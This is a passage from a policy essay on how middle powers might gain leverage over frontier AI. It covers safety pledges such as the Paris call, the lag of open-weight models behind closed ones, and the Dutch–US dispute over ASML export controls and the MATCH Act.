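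Middle powers can also ask for safer models. King Charles III invited AI companies to Dumfries House in Scotland, and two months of negotiations followed. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the signatories of the resulting ten principles for responsible development in December 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity for British–American relations, drafted the text. The principles show that developers will still come when a middle power invites them, though they gave up little by signing. Forethought's demand for superintelligence that refuses to help attack other countries would require Washington to give up far more.

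The EU's AI Act includes binding rules for frontier developers, which can demand more than pledges do. Leicht doubts that the EU could enforce these rules once they became burdensome, because a developer could ask the US government for help. Leicht argues that safety advocates in middle powers should work on defences instead, such as protection against AI-enabled crime and support for workers who lose income to American AI. These would help even if nobody outside the United States and China influences how developers build the models. Leicht also warns that if AI damages their economies badly enough, governments with positions in the chip supply chain might try to halt AI development out of desperation, despite the ruinous consequences.

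### The Paris call

The most prominent recent attempt by middle powers to make frontier AI safer was the Paris call for AI safety and security, which Macron launched at the Élysée Palace on 9 November 2026. About 50 people took part, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, but neither the United States nor China signed. Google and Meta did not sign either.

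The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, along with ten companies and four civil-society groups. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out the Japanese developer Sakana AI without explanation. The nine states have about 14% of world GDP and 4% of the world's population, too little to meet either condition of the Conjecture and ControlAI treaty.

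The signatories made three main commitments:

- **Evaluation.** They will develop common standards for testing frontier models, with attention to cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and will publish the findings that are not sensitive in a shared format.
- **Responsibility.** Developers will disclose what their models can do and the risks they know of, and will support independent testing "where appropriate". They will also keep the means to shut models down, including during training and internal use.
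- **Warnings.** Governments and companies will share information about serious incidents, and governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

The commitment on shutdown is the most interesting because it covers models that a company never sells, but developers decide for themselves when to use it. The French safety group CeSIA said the call lacked teeth, and the signatories agreed on no common limits on risk. Josh Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, notes that nobody has explained how governments will enforce it or how well it can work without the two leading countries. The French and Dutch versions list verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version omits it, which suggests cautious, or perhaps hurried, drafting.

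The call does not mention export controls, supplies or penalties. The Netherlands and Japan signed it without offering or threatening anything, and a week later Japan and Britain appeared in the photograph of the American-led declaration on protecting AI technology. Both governments evidently see safety cooperation as compatible with loyalty to Washington, but the Conjecture and ControlAI treaty would make the two incompatible.

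### Money for new ideas

The Astralis Foundation, a philanthropic funder, is trying to get more people to work on these questions. It and another funder, Macroscopic Ventures, invited researchers, writers and organisers to apply by 23 October 2026 for about $10 million in grants, most of them between $100,000 and $2 million. The topics include building leverage, using it to make AI safer and helping the great powers coordinate. The foundation expects AI that can automate AI research within a decade, and possibly much sooner.

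Bengio and Leicht are among the advisers. Leicht had complained that safety funders neglected middle powers' national interests, and the call partly addresses this by funding work on how these countries can stay relevant as well as work on safety. The foundation's examples of middle powers include Switzerland, Singapore and Australia but not India. India is the only middle power that could bring the Conjecture and ControlAI treaty into force with the EU alone. The foundation says it has no fixed list and is open to proposals from others. It promised final decisions within eight weeks, so those who applied on the last day should hear by 18 December.

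## Whether the best models matter enough to bargain for

An access deal or a joint lab makes sense only if frontier models are worth the trouble of getting. The fourth strategy is based on the assumption that they usually aren't. A country would leave the frontier to others, run whatever models are cheap and good enough, and focus on using them well. This would cost far less than the Moonshot and give Washington less leverage. Whether it is wise depends on how much better the best models are than the cheap ones, and on how fast they improve.

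### The case for using AI well

Leicht and Dean Ball, who has advised the White House on AI, argue in *The Race Worth Winning* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) that middle powers can still win one race, the race to adapt frontier AI to their economies and governments. Middle powers have no say in whether or how others build AI, but they have working companies and ministries that AI could improve, which the poorest countries often lack.

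How widely a country uses AI could matter more than the quality of its models. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best American model makes people 20% more productive at the tasks they use it for, and an open-weight model makes them 15% more productive. A country that uses the American model for 10% of its work raises its output by 2%. A country that uses the open-weight model for 20% of its work raises its output by 3%. To match the first country's gain with the weaker model, a country would only have to use it for about 13.3% of its work instead of 10%. Retraining workers, improving data and simplifying rules could plausibly achieve that.

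Brookings adds that near-frontier Chinese open-weight models are very cheap to obtain, which weakens the business case for building another general-purpose model. It would rather see middle powers supply AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and ports. Regulators and insurers in those sectors may reject a Chinese control system at any price. Japan's Noetra project, which has 44 companies and organisations as investors, is developing models for robots and factories. Rival manufacturers could improve a shared model through federated training.

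This plan would face competition from China, which installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and has about 2 million at work, roughly 4.5 times as many as Japan. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, which the United States could restrict through export controls. Brookings expects a credible joint effort to cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, about as much as Leicht's joint lab, so industrial AI on this scale is not a cheap alternative to building frontier models.

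Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) offers a more modest version, with four ways for a country to gain more control over AI: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share resources with other countries, or hedge. Hedging comes closest to the fourth strategy. A government that hedges combines AI from several foreign suppliers and builds its own only where it needs independence, for example in defence. Japan rents American cloud services and models but pays for Japanese-language models for its public services.

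Open-weight models make hedging easier, because a country can adapt several of them and drop any that disappoint. But Chatham House warns that combining American cloud services, Chinese hardware and domestic models takes considerable expertise. A country can also become locked in to one supplier without noticing, as its data formats and software interfaces come to depend on that supplier. Each supplier's government may also distrust a customer that buys from the others. Chatham House advises governments to set money aside and agree terms with alternative suppliers before they need them.

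Many officials also distrust advice to buy the best models. Leicht, in *The Delhi Gap*, reports that middle powers discount American talk of superintelligence because the companies behind it charge much more for their strongest models. Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, accuses *Europe 2031* of suggesting that Europe should pay almost any price for access. The companies' commercial interest is a good reason to check their claims but doesn't make them false, and researchers have measured how far ahead the expensive models are.

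### Why Leicht recommends several strategies

Leicht has recommended supply-chain leverage, import deals, adoption and, in *The Moonshot*, a plan for a joint lab. These proposals rest on different assumptions about access to the best American models. If Americans sell them freely, a middle power should import them and concentrate on using them. If sales might stop, it needs something to bargain with. The joint lab is for a future in which Washington refuses to sell at all. The introduction to the interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* leaves out this condition and presents the lab as what middle powers should do.

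Even adoption, as Leicht and Ball describe it, relies on frontier AI from abroad. Two of the four questions they leave open for governments are how to guarantee those imports for the long term, and how to support citizens when income shifts from wages to capital and from the countries that use AI to those that build it. In the example above, the country with the American model might send much of its 2% gain to California in fees, while the country with the open-weight model would pay the developer no fees.

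Leicht's *Import Imperatives* argues that having the very best models matters for three reasons. Companies may compete on such thin margins that a slightly better model decides who wins, as in high-speed trading, where firms pay heavily to save microseconds. Regulators and courts may face a flood of AI-written filings that they can handle only with comparable AI. A country whose defenders use weaker AI than its attackers will be less safe.

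In all these cases, a model's value depends on how it compares with a rival's. A company that loses every contract to a slightly better-equipped competitor does not get three-quarters of the benefit. But much of the work in an economy, such as writing nurses' notes or making town planning decisions, improves with a good model whatever model other countries use. A government could therefore pay for frontier models in contested fields such as finance and cyber defence and use cheaper ones for most of the rest.

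Leicht distinguishes three risks for importers. If a supplier raises its prices, the customer needs to be able to switch. If a supplier cuts back deliveries because compute is short, the customer needs other suppliers in different places and some computing power at home, since AI services can't be stockpiled like oil. In case the supplier's government stops access altogether, Leicht recommends secure domestic data centres for national security work and a fast-follower in a friendly country as a fallback. Leicht thus accepts second-best models as insurance, but not as a replacement for imports.

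### Carnegie's four worlds

In October 2026 Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment proposed that a middle power should choose its strategy based on the speed of progress at the frontier and the frontier premium, meaning how much more useful the best models are than free or cheap ones. Combining these two variables gives four possible worlds.

In the scenario called Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. Huge amounts of compute bring dramatic gains, and American developers learn to stop rivals from copying their models. The United States keeps its lead in chips, partly through export controls, so China falls further behind. As models gain military and cyber abilities, Washington limits who may use them. Allied governments might negotiate special access for their agencies, but the public gets little. The advice to middle powers in this scenario is to hold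 a position in the supply chain, or create some other form of mutual dependence, that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off.

The names of the other three worlds suggest that they cover the remaining combinations. The table pairs each world with the priority its conditions imply. Only the first priority is Carnegie's advice.

| World | Progress | Frontier premium | Sensible priority |
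|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Use supply-chain leverage to secure access |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Reorganise companies and public services quickly around models that everyone can get |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Negotiate a place among the favoured customers, and use the extra time to build alternatives |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Spread cheap AI widely and invest in skills |

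Georgetown Law's *Diffuse and Democratize* offers similar advice for two of these worlds. If progress is fast and copying is easy, a head start in compute is only temporary, and how quickly institutions can put AI to use matters most. If progress is slower and bottlenecks last, control of chips and data centres becomes crucial, and small countries come to depend on whoever has it.

Winter-Levy and colleagues think chokepoints are most valuable where AI most threatens middle powers' economic and political standing. They also claim that a chokepoint helps in almost every future. That holds up well for Chokepoint World and Tiered Access, where middle powers would have something worth demanding. In the two worlds with a small premium, a chokepoint would still earn money, but a government would have little reason to risk a trade war to get a model barely better than a free one.

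*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) reaches a compatible result with a different grid, based on how interchangeable AI models will become and how much capital it will take to build a competitive one. Suppliers of chips and compute do well in all four of the grid's futures, but only one justifies the valuations of the leading AI developers. Europe does best if general-purpose models become interchangeable but lasting advantages appear in fields with private data, which is roughly the future Brookings wants to prepare for.

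But a chokepoint takes a long time to build. Carnegie's example of a bet that paid off, Taiwan's investment in semiconductors, dates from the early 1980s. The advice is therefore much more useful to the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea than to a country that would have to start now.

### How far behind the free models are

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones, which developers offer only as a service, has widened slightly. On the research group's scale of model ability, which combines many tests, the open-weight models were on average four months and 8 points behind between January and May 2026. Epoch AI had measured a lag of three months and 7 points in October 2025.

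Four months may understate the lag. Epoch estimated in September 2026 that the best score on this scale had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that pace, 8 points of progress would take almost seven months. The two figures can differ because the best score rises in jumps. An open-weight model may match what the best closed model could do four months ago, just before a large improvement.

Other measurements also suggest a longer lag, depending on the test.

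| What researchers measured | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's combined scale, October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI's combined scale, early 2026 | 4 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Cyber abilities, UK AI Security Institute, August 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Cyber abilities, Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

*How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests. Developers can train on public questions, or on questions much like them, so a high public score may overstate what a model can do with unfamiliar work. A company's own tasks are probably closer to the private tests. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to summarizing the gap in a single number because that hides which abilities open models lack. A translation agency might notice no difference between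 open and closed models, even if a software company finds the cheaper open model useless.

The evidence is mixed on whether open-weight models are catching up in cyber abilities. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the British institute saw the gap closing. Two months later, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* still put the gap at six to seven months, at the upper end of the British range. It also reports that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

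A country that used only open-weight models would have the same tools for finding security flaws as ordinary criminals, and would be about half a year behind a hostile intelligence service that had a frontier model. Cyber defence is therefore the clearest case for paying more for frontier models.

Open-weight developers keep up partly through distillation, which means training their models on stronger models' answers. The measurements do not separate the effect of distillation from that of the developers' own research, so they cannot show how much the gap would grow if distillation stopped. These developers would lose that help if American companies stopped selling their best models or learned to detect customers who copy them. Leicht warns that China could also stop releasing strong open-weight models once other countries relied on them.

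The gap between open-weight models and the best models is larger than published figures suggest, because the public cannot use some of the best models. According to Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, a handful of American firms had a two-month head start with the most capable model by late May 2026. Someone who relied on an open-weight model four months behind the public frontier would have been about six months behind those firms. *Beware the Permanent Periphery* adds that a later executive order gives the US government up to 30 days with new frontier models before the public gets them.

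The even stronger internal models that Axios reported on in November would widen the gap, and an ordinary access deal would not cover them. If the decisive advantage comes from models that labs never release, a middle power gains little from buying access to the public ones. It would need enough leverage to get access to the internal models, a lab of its own, or an agreement that stopped all developers from building such models.

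### How fast the frontier is moving

On 5 November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speedup probably comes from AI helping with the research. In the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers.

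A few weeks earlier Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. Its internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building newer AI was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

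The two reports can both be right, since they concern different companies and use different measures. METR's estimate covers only tasks with clear instructions and a clear test of success, which AI can practise most easily. Work such as reorganising a hospital lacks both, so the economy outside the laboratories may change more slowly than the estimate suggests. When Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had reached its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, it cited its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not what it had seen current models do.

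Even steady progress is fast by government standards. Epoch AI compares a 7-point gap to the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, so 14 points a year amounts to two such steps. Models would advance six steps in the three years a ministry might take to buy and install a system.

The frontier premium also depends on how fast AI improves, as Winter-Levy and colleagues acknowledge. If open-weight models stay the same number of months behind while the frontier moves twice as fast, the gap in ability doubles. The lag might also grow, because leading developers can use their best research agents internally before anyone else gets them. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, warns that if AI can rapidly improve itself and still needs enormous resources, middle powers will never catch up, and they will be wrong to hope that using AI matters as much as inventing it.

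RAND, an American research institute, modelled when such a gap becomes permanent. In its model, blocs differ in how advanced their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware and capital they have accumulated. A lead can become irreversible because better AI speeds up AI research, but widespread use can also help widen the gap. So a country with access to excellent models could still fall behind for good if its companies were slow to use them, which supports the fourth strategy even if progress is rapid.

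Experts disagree sharply about how many actors will be able to develop frontier models in 2035. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* surveyed more than 350 experts in 2026. Of these, 46% expected only two or three actors to have the ability, and 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other actors. Only 10% chose a position near the middle of the scale, so a government that planned for the average answer would be planning for a future that few of these experts expect.

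### Which strategy the evidence favours

Progress in late 2026 is fast by either company's account, so the two slow worlds look unlikely for now. For models that anyone can buy or download, the gap is roughly four to ten months, depending on the test. For most companies and public offices, that looks more like Transform or Die than Chokepoint World, because they would gain more from reorganising their work around models they already have access to than from getting the next American model a few months earlier. This favours the fourth strategy, with open-weight models as a fallback if foreign services become unavailable.

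For cyber defence and intelligence, the evidence points towards Chokepoint World. The lag there is about half a year even against public models, early access matters, and the strongest systems may stay secret. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* draws a distinction that helps explain why the two sectors differ. If AI's value is mainly military, a great power loses little by keeping its best models to itself. If its value is mainly economic, the leader benefits from its lead only when the models spread through the economy and ideally to allies, so it has reasons to sell.

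A middle power could therefore save its leverage for a narrow demand, such as early access to the best models for the agencies that protect its banks and power grid, and let the rest of its economy buy whichever models meet its needs. Washington could grant this more easily than guaranteed access for every user, although its security officials would care most about these models.

The evidence gives the least support to a joint frontier lab. The best models are some months ahead, so most users do not need such a lab. It would open several years from now, and if the frontier is speeding up, it would start far behind. It would fit best in Tiered Access, where the best models are much better but progress is slow enough for a newcomer to catch up. The case for it would be stronger if the lag on private tests grew to well over a year, or if China decided to stop releasing strong open-weight models.

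## What ASML gained the Dutch in Washington

Even a narrow demand for early access can work only if Washington believes that refusing could harm US interests. The best evidence on this comes from the Netherlands, which has argued with the US government since 2022 about which chipmaking machines can be sold to China. The dispute has centred on the older DUV immersion machines, which print through a thin film of water and which Chinese fabs rely on to make advanced chips.

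In May 2026 Dylan published *Challenges to Chokepoints*, an essay that uses these negotiations to test whether a chokepoint brings leverage. Dylan led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute before moving to Harvard, and interviewed senior former American and Dutch officials involved in the talks. The essay treats ASML as a "most likely" case, meaning that if the strongest chokepoint gave the Dutch no leverage, governments with weaker ones should expect little.

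### Six steps in two years

| Date | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | Required licences for 11 types of American chipmaking equipment that China could use to make advanced chips |
| January 2023 | Both | Agreed, in a deal they never published, to limit exports of immersion machines to China |
| June 2023 | Netherlands | Required licences for immersion machines with an overlay error of 1.5 nanometres or less |
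| October 2023 | United States | Required American licences for ASML machines with an error of more than 1.5 and up to 2.4 nanometres, if they were going to advanced fabs |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Required Dutch licences for the same range |
| December 2024 | United States | Used the foreign direct product rule to control ASML machines re-exported from third countries |

Overlay is how precisely a machine lines up a new pattern with the one beneath it. It matters because a fab without EUV has to expose the same layer several times, and each exposure must fit between the lines of the last. An error of 1.5 nanometres is 7.5% of the width of a 20-nanometre line, and an error of 2.4 nanometres is 12%. The Dutch rule of June 2023 covered ASML's three best immersion models. The American rule four months later also covered two older ones, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i.

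The American rules of October 2022 covered only American equipment, so Washington needed other governments to adopt similar controls. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said that November that the US could not simply impose changes, "because the Americans need us too". President Biden raised the matter with Prime Minister Mark Rutte at the White House in January 2023, and Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, concluded a deal later that month.

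In October 2023 the US government stopped relying on Dutch consent. It normally claims authority over a foreign-made machine bound for China only if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of the machine's value. For these ASML models it lowered the threshold to zero. A €70 million machine with €7 million of American parts, or 10% of its value, would previously have fallen outside American law, but under the new rule a single American circuit board was enough to require a licence from Washington.

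Eleven months later the Dutch government adopted the same limits, and the American rule stopped applying to Dutch exports. Dutch officials could again decide on the licences themselves, but Washington had drawn up the list of machines covered. The American rules of December 2024 likewise exempted machines shipped directly from the Netherlands, which by then had matching controls.

### Signs of Dutch influence

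The Dutch accepted export controls that threatened a large business they wanted to keep. Their China policy was more concerned with dependence on Chinese imports than with exports. In 2024, 70% of ASML's immersion machine sales came from China, and the company spent €16 billion on suppliers, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU. A former US official told Dylan that the Dutch acted because the United States "was forcing them to".

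The United States seems to have had to make concessions to win Dutch consent. The controls of October 2022 put American toolmakers, above all Lam Research, at a disadvantage before any ally had committed itself. They also addressed a Dutch complaint that American etching and deposition tools were helping Chinese fabs manage without EUV. Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, said at the time that allies kept asking whether the United States had "skin in the game", and he called the controls a down payment. One former official described them to Dylan as a bet that the Dutch would agree quickly.

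The Dutch also seemed to gain time, as their first controls came five months after the deal. In September 2023 the government issued licences that let ASML keep shipping the restricted machines until January 2024, and ASML reportedly sent 21 DUV machines to China in October and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023.

Even the zero threshold may have suited the Dutch. It let them tell Beijing that Washington had forced them to act, which gave China less reason to punish them.

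Interviewees from both countries named ASML as one source of Dutch influence. They also mentioned a small group of officials who could match the Americans on technical detail, the government's habit of negotiating together with ASML, and the personal attention of Rutte and the Dutch national security adviser, Geoffrey van Leeuwen.

### Why Dylan rejects them

Dylan argues that Washington would not have imposed the October 2022 controls unless it expected them to slow Chinese chipmaking, so they were not simply a favour to the Dutch. The two governments had also agreed the whole timetable for the January deal in advance, so the delay is not evidence that one of them was holding out.

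The Americans had not expected the Dutch licences to let so many machines go to China. One former US official said the Dutch commitment had been "garbled or misunderstood or not totally embraced". Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo raised the sales with ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, in November 2023. According to a US official, Wennink blamed the Dutch government. The government was also surprised by how much ASML had sold, and Rutte reportedly reprimanded Wennink. In January 2024 the government revoked licences for two of the models.

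The episode also shows a weakness in state control of a chokepoint. ASML wants to sell its machines, and the Dutch government did not know in time how many the company was selling to China. A government that wanted to threaten a stoppage would need much closer control over the company.

The foreign direct product rule would have let Washington control ASML's sales without asking the Dutch. One former official called it a "pistol on the table", and another said it would have been very easy to use. When Dylan asked why they had waited, some worried that foreign companies would replace American parts to escape the rule and so weaken American power in the long run. The main reason was Biden's commitment to alliances. Sullivan has said publicly that with allies, "you work with them rather than coerce them".

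No former US official cited fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason to delay, and several regretted not moving faster. They knew the Netherlands controlled a chokepoint, but the possibility of the Dutch using it against the United States did not affect their decisions.

I find the argument about retaliation stronger than the one about October 2022.

 

Washington may have wanted those controls anyway, but it chose to impose them alone and let its own companies lose sales first. This was a small but real concession in return for Dutch cooperation, and a year later Washington was no longer willing to make it.

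### American parts and software in a Dutch machine

American law can reach ASML's machines because so much of their technology is American. In 1996 Congress cut funding for EUV research at the Department of Energy, and the chipmaker Intel set up a consortium to continue it. ASML started its own programme with Zeiss, and the two efforts merged in 1999. Trade tensions with Tokyo kept the Japanese lithography companies Nikon and Canon out. ASML received a licence to use the American research and bought the leading American lithography company, Silicon Valley Group, in 2001. No other lithography company then had access to the American patents.

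ASML still makes its EUV machines under that licence from the Department of Energy. Its largest research base outside Europe is Silicon Valley Group's former site in Wilton, Connecticut. Its subsidiary Cymer, in San Diego, builds the EUV light source with the German company TRUMPF. Another subsidiary, in San Jose, California, makes electron-beam tools that find defects on wafers. The EUV machines also contain chips that American companies designed with American software.

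Washington can claim authority over a finished machine because it contains American parts or relies on American software, and it can fine ASML's American subsidiaries if the parent company disobeys. It could also stop Cymer from sending light sources to the Netherlands. That would end production of new EUV machines, including the ones TSMC needs to make Nvidia's processors, so it would hurt the United States much more than the legal route would.

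ASML could replace some American parts. For example, the Japanese company Gigaphoton makes lasers for DUV machines. But replacing the EUV light source would take many years, and removing every American part would not by itself exempt a machine from the foreign direct product rule.

Dylan explains the pattern with structural power, which the political economist Susan Strange defined as the power to decide "how things shall be done". The United States dominates chip design and has influence at most other steps of the supply chain, so it can almost always find an American element in a foreign product and can answer any Dutch measure with a more painful one.

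### Three conditions for leverage

Dylan concludes that a middle power has meaningful leverage only if it meets three conditions:

1. It controls a chokepoint that the leading power cannot easily replace.
2. Losing access would cost the leading power more than it costs the middle power.
3. The middle power can withstand escalation, in the same field or in others, at least for as long as the dispute matters.

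The Netherlands meets the requirement that a supplier be hard to replace for EUV machines and for servicing. Its position is less secure in immersion machines, because Nikon also makes them.

Whether it meets the requirement on cost depends on how one measures the loss. If the Dutch stopped all ASML's deliveries for a year, they might lose $50 billion in sales, a little less than four times the company's sales in its record third quarter of 2026. That is nearly 4% of Dutch output of about $1.3 trillion, though the true loss would be smaller because some of the money goes to foreign suppliers. The United States, with an output of about $30 trillion, would have to lose about $1.15 trillion to lose the same share. Its total loss might exceed $50 billion, but most of the damage would come a year or two later, when the missing machines would have been producing chips.

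Withdrawing engineers and spare parts would hurt chipmakers much sooner, and at first ASML would lose only its service income. But customers would never fully trust ASML again.

The Netherlands falls furthest short on escalation. Washington could retaliate by tightening the rules on ASML, or through banking, tariffs or defence. A former official told Dylan that using ASML as a weapon would take a "level of risk acceptance" that the Dutch had not shown. Another found it hard to imagine them winning if both sides kept retaliating. Dylan thinks throttling EUV deliveries would mean mutually assured destruction at best.

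Owning a chokepoint can bring a country money as well as leverage. ASML earns the Netherlands a great deal, and Dylan expects its machines to become a main bottleneck for AI, which would let the company charge much higher prices.

### How far one case reaches

The essay previews a longer paper. Dylan spent only a few weeks on the research and does not give the number of interviews, so there were probably few. The officials were also looking back on talks in which the Dutch had never retaliated, and people tend to forget having worried about a danger that did not materialise.

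The Dutch government did not threaten to withhold anything from American customers either. The interviews therefore show that a chokepoint the Dutch did not threaten to use did not frighten Washington, but an explicit threat might have had a different effect. Such a threat would also have been strange, because the dispute was about sales to China, and the Dutch would have had to stop supplying chipmakers in the United States, their ally, to keep supplying those in China.

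It is hard to tell how much of the Dutch influence in Washington came from the alliance and how much from ASML. Biden's officials valued the voluntary cooperation of many allies, but a country without ASML would hardly have received so much of Sullivan's attention. The Dutch gained influence in the form of a hearing, advance notice and time, but hardly any leverage.

Biden's friendly approach to allies limits the findings in two ways. A less friendly US administration might use the foreign direct product rule at once, which would leave the Dutch worse off. But any fear of Dutch retaliation may also have gone unseen, because officials who had already decided against coercion had no need to think about how the Dutch would respond.

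ASML may not be the most likely case. South Korea's memory chips and Taiwan's chip packaging would meet the cost condition much sooner, although both countries would fare worse than the Netherlands in an escalation.

### The MATCH Act

A bill now before Congress could provide a second case, under a US administration that coerces allies more readily. Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. According to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026), it would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American limits on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If an ally did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to that ally's equipment. The bill covers more DUV machines than the existing rules.

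Biden's officials could keep threatening unilateral export controls indefinitely without imposing them. The MATCH Act would require their successors to impose the controls when the 150 days ran out. That would leave a foreign government less to negotiate about with the White House, and it would have to persuade Congress instead.

IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the act could put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. That would be most of its Chinese business. ASML expects China to account for around 20% of this year's sales, which would be at most about €9.4 billion ($11 billion) even if every quarter matched its record of €11.7 billion. China's share is down from nearly a third last year because AI companies elsewhere are buying more. Complying would therefore hurt ASML less than it would have in 2024.

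The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, lobbied against the bill in Washington in June, the month the Netherlands joined Pax Silica. He argued that export controls work best when countries cooperate out of conviction (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). The visit was poorly timed, because a week earlier Bloomberg had reported that Lutnick accused ASML of circumventing the controls and said one of its most sophisticated machines had reached China. ASML denied it.

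In July the three export-control measures, including the MATCH Act, moved towards inclusion in the annual defence bill. Beijing called this a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Support for the chip measures grew in November, after reports linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a businesswoman whom US officials suspect of spying for China.

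The Dutch became blunter as the vote approached. The foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went much too far (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). The Dutch parliament wrote to American lawmakers that the bill could undermine the technological lead it was meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, had similarly argued in October that limits on sales would push Chinese companies to develop their own tools faster.

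Sjoerdsma has sought support in Brussels, since the bill would affect the whole EU. On 30 November he said he felt backed by large EU countries and by the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, according to Nieuws.nl's *Sjoerdsma voelt steun vanuit Brussel voor verzet Match Act* (2026). France's support has been the most visible. Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten, standing next to Macron in Paris on 2 December, called the bill extremely unwise and argued that existing agreements already addressed American concerns. Germany has as much reason to object, because Zeiss and TRUMPF supply ASML, but its government has been less prominent in the dispute.

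Sjoerdsma also told parliament that the cabinet was preparing for the bill to pass, but he did not publicly commit to a particular response. The EU could use its Anti-Coercion Instrument if enough member states agreed. It could also add the MATCH Act to the list of American laws that its blocking statute forbids European companies to obey. ASML would then be unable to comply with both European and American law, and American courts can reach its subsidiaries in California and Connecticut. In their statements so far, the Dutch have relied on argument and have not threatened to withhold machines, parts or engineers.

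### The vote and what follows

On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). He was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures' supporters needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The earlier text had banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators had also softened this to a requirement for American permission. Dutch lobbying may have helped, but other companies also had reasons to want the change, including Samsung and SK Hynix, which run memory fabs in China.

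Congress is due to vote in mid-December. The Dutch news agency ANP sees almost no chance of stopping the MATCH Act while it is part of the defence bill (*Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML*, Dagblad010, 2026). Darrell West of Brookings said President Trump would have to sign almost anything in that bill because he wants the military spending (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, Marketplace, 2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures pass at up to 65% and expected some bargaining first. On 5 December, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (The Hague Insider, 2026) reported that Jetten would appeal directly to Congress.

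If Congress drops the MATCH Act, the cause could easily be domestic, though it will look like a Dutch victory. Last year Nvidia, with help from the White House, lobbied to strip a similar measure from the defence bill. Dutch leverage would be the better explanation only if lawmakers or officials had worried about losing ASML's machines or engineers.

If the bill becomes law around 20 December and the 150 days start then, the Netherlands will have until about 19 May 2027 to match the American rules. If it does so and gets nothing in return, it will have repeated what happened in September 2024, despite open opposition from the prime minister, parliament and several European partners. Dylan's finding would then no longer depend on the American government being friendly to its allies. Generous licences for servicing, or a promise of early access to frontier models, would suggest that the Dutch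 had some influence.

The Dutch could also refuse and leave Washington to impose the controls itself. ASML would probably obey because of its American subsidiaries, and the Dutch government could again tell Beijing that it had no choice. This would show that the American content in the machines is enough for Washington to enforce controls without Dutch consent.

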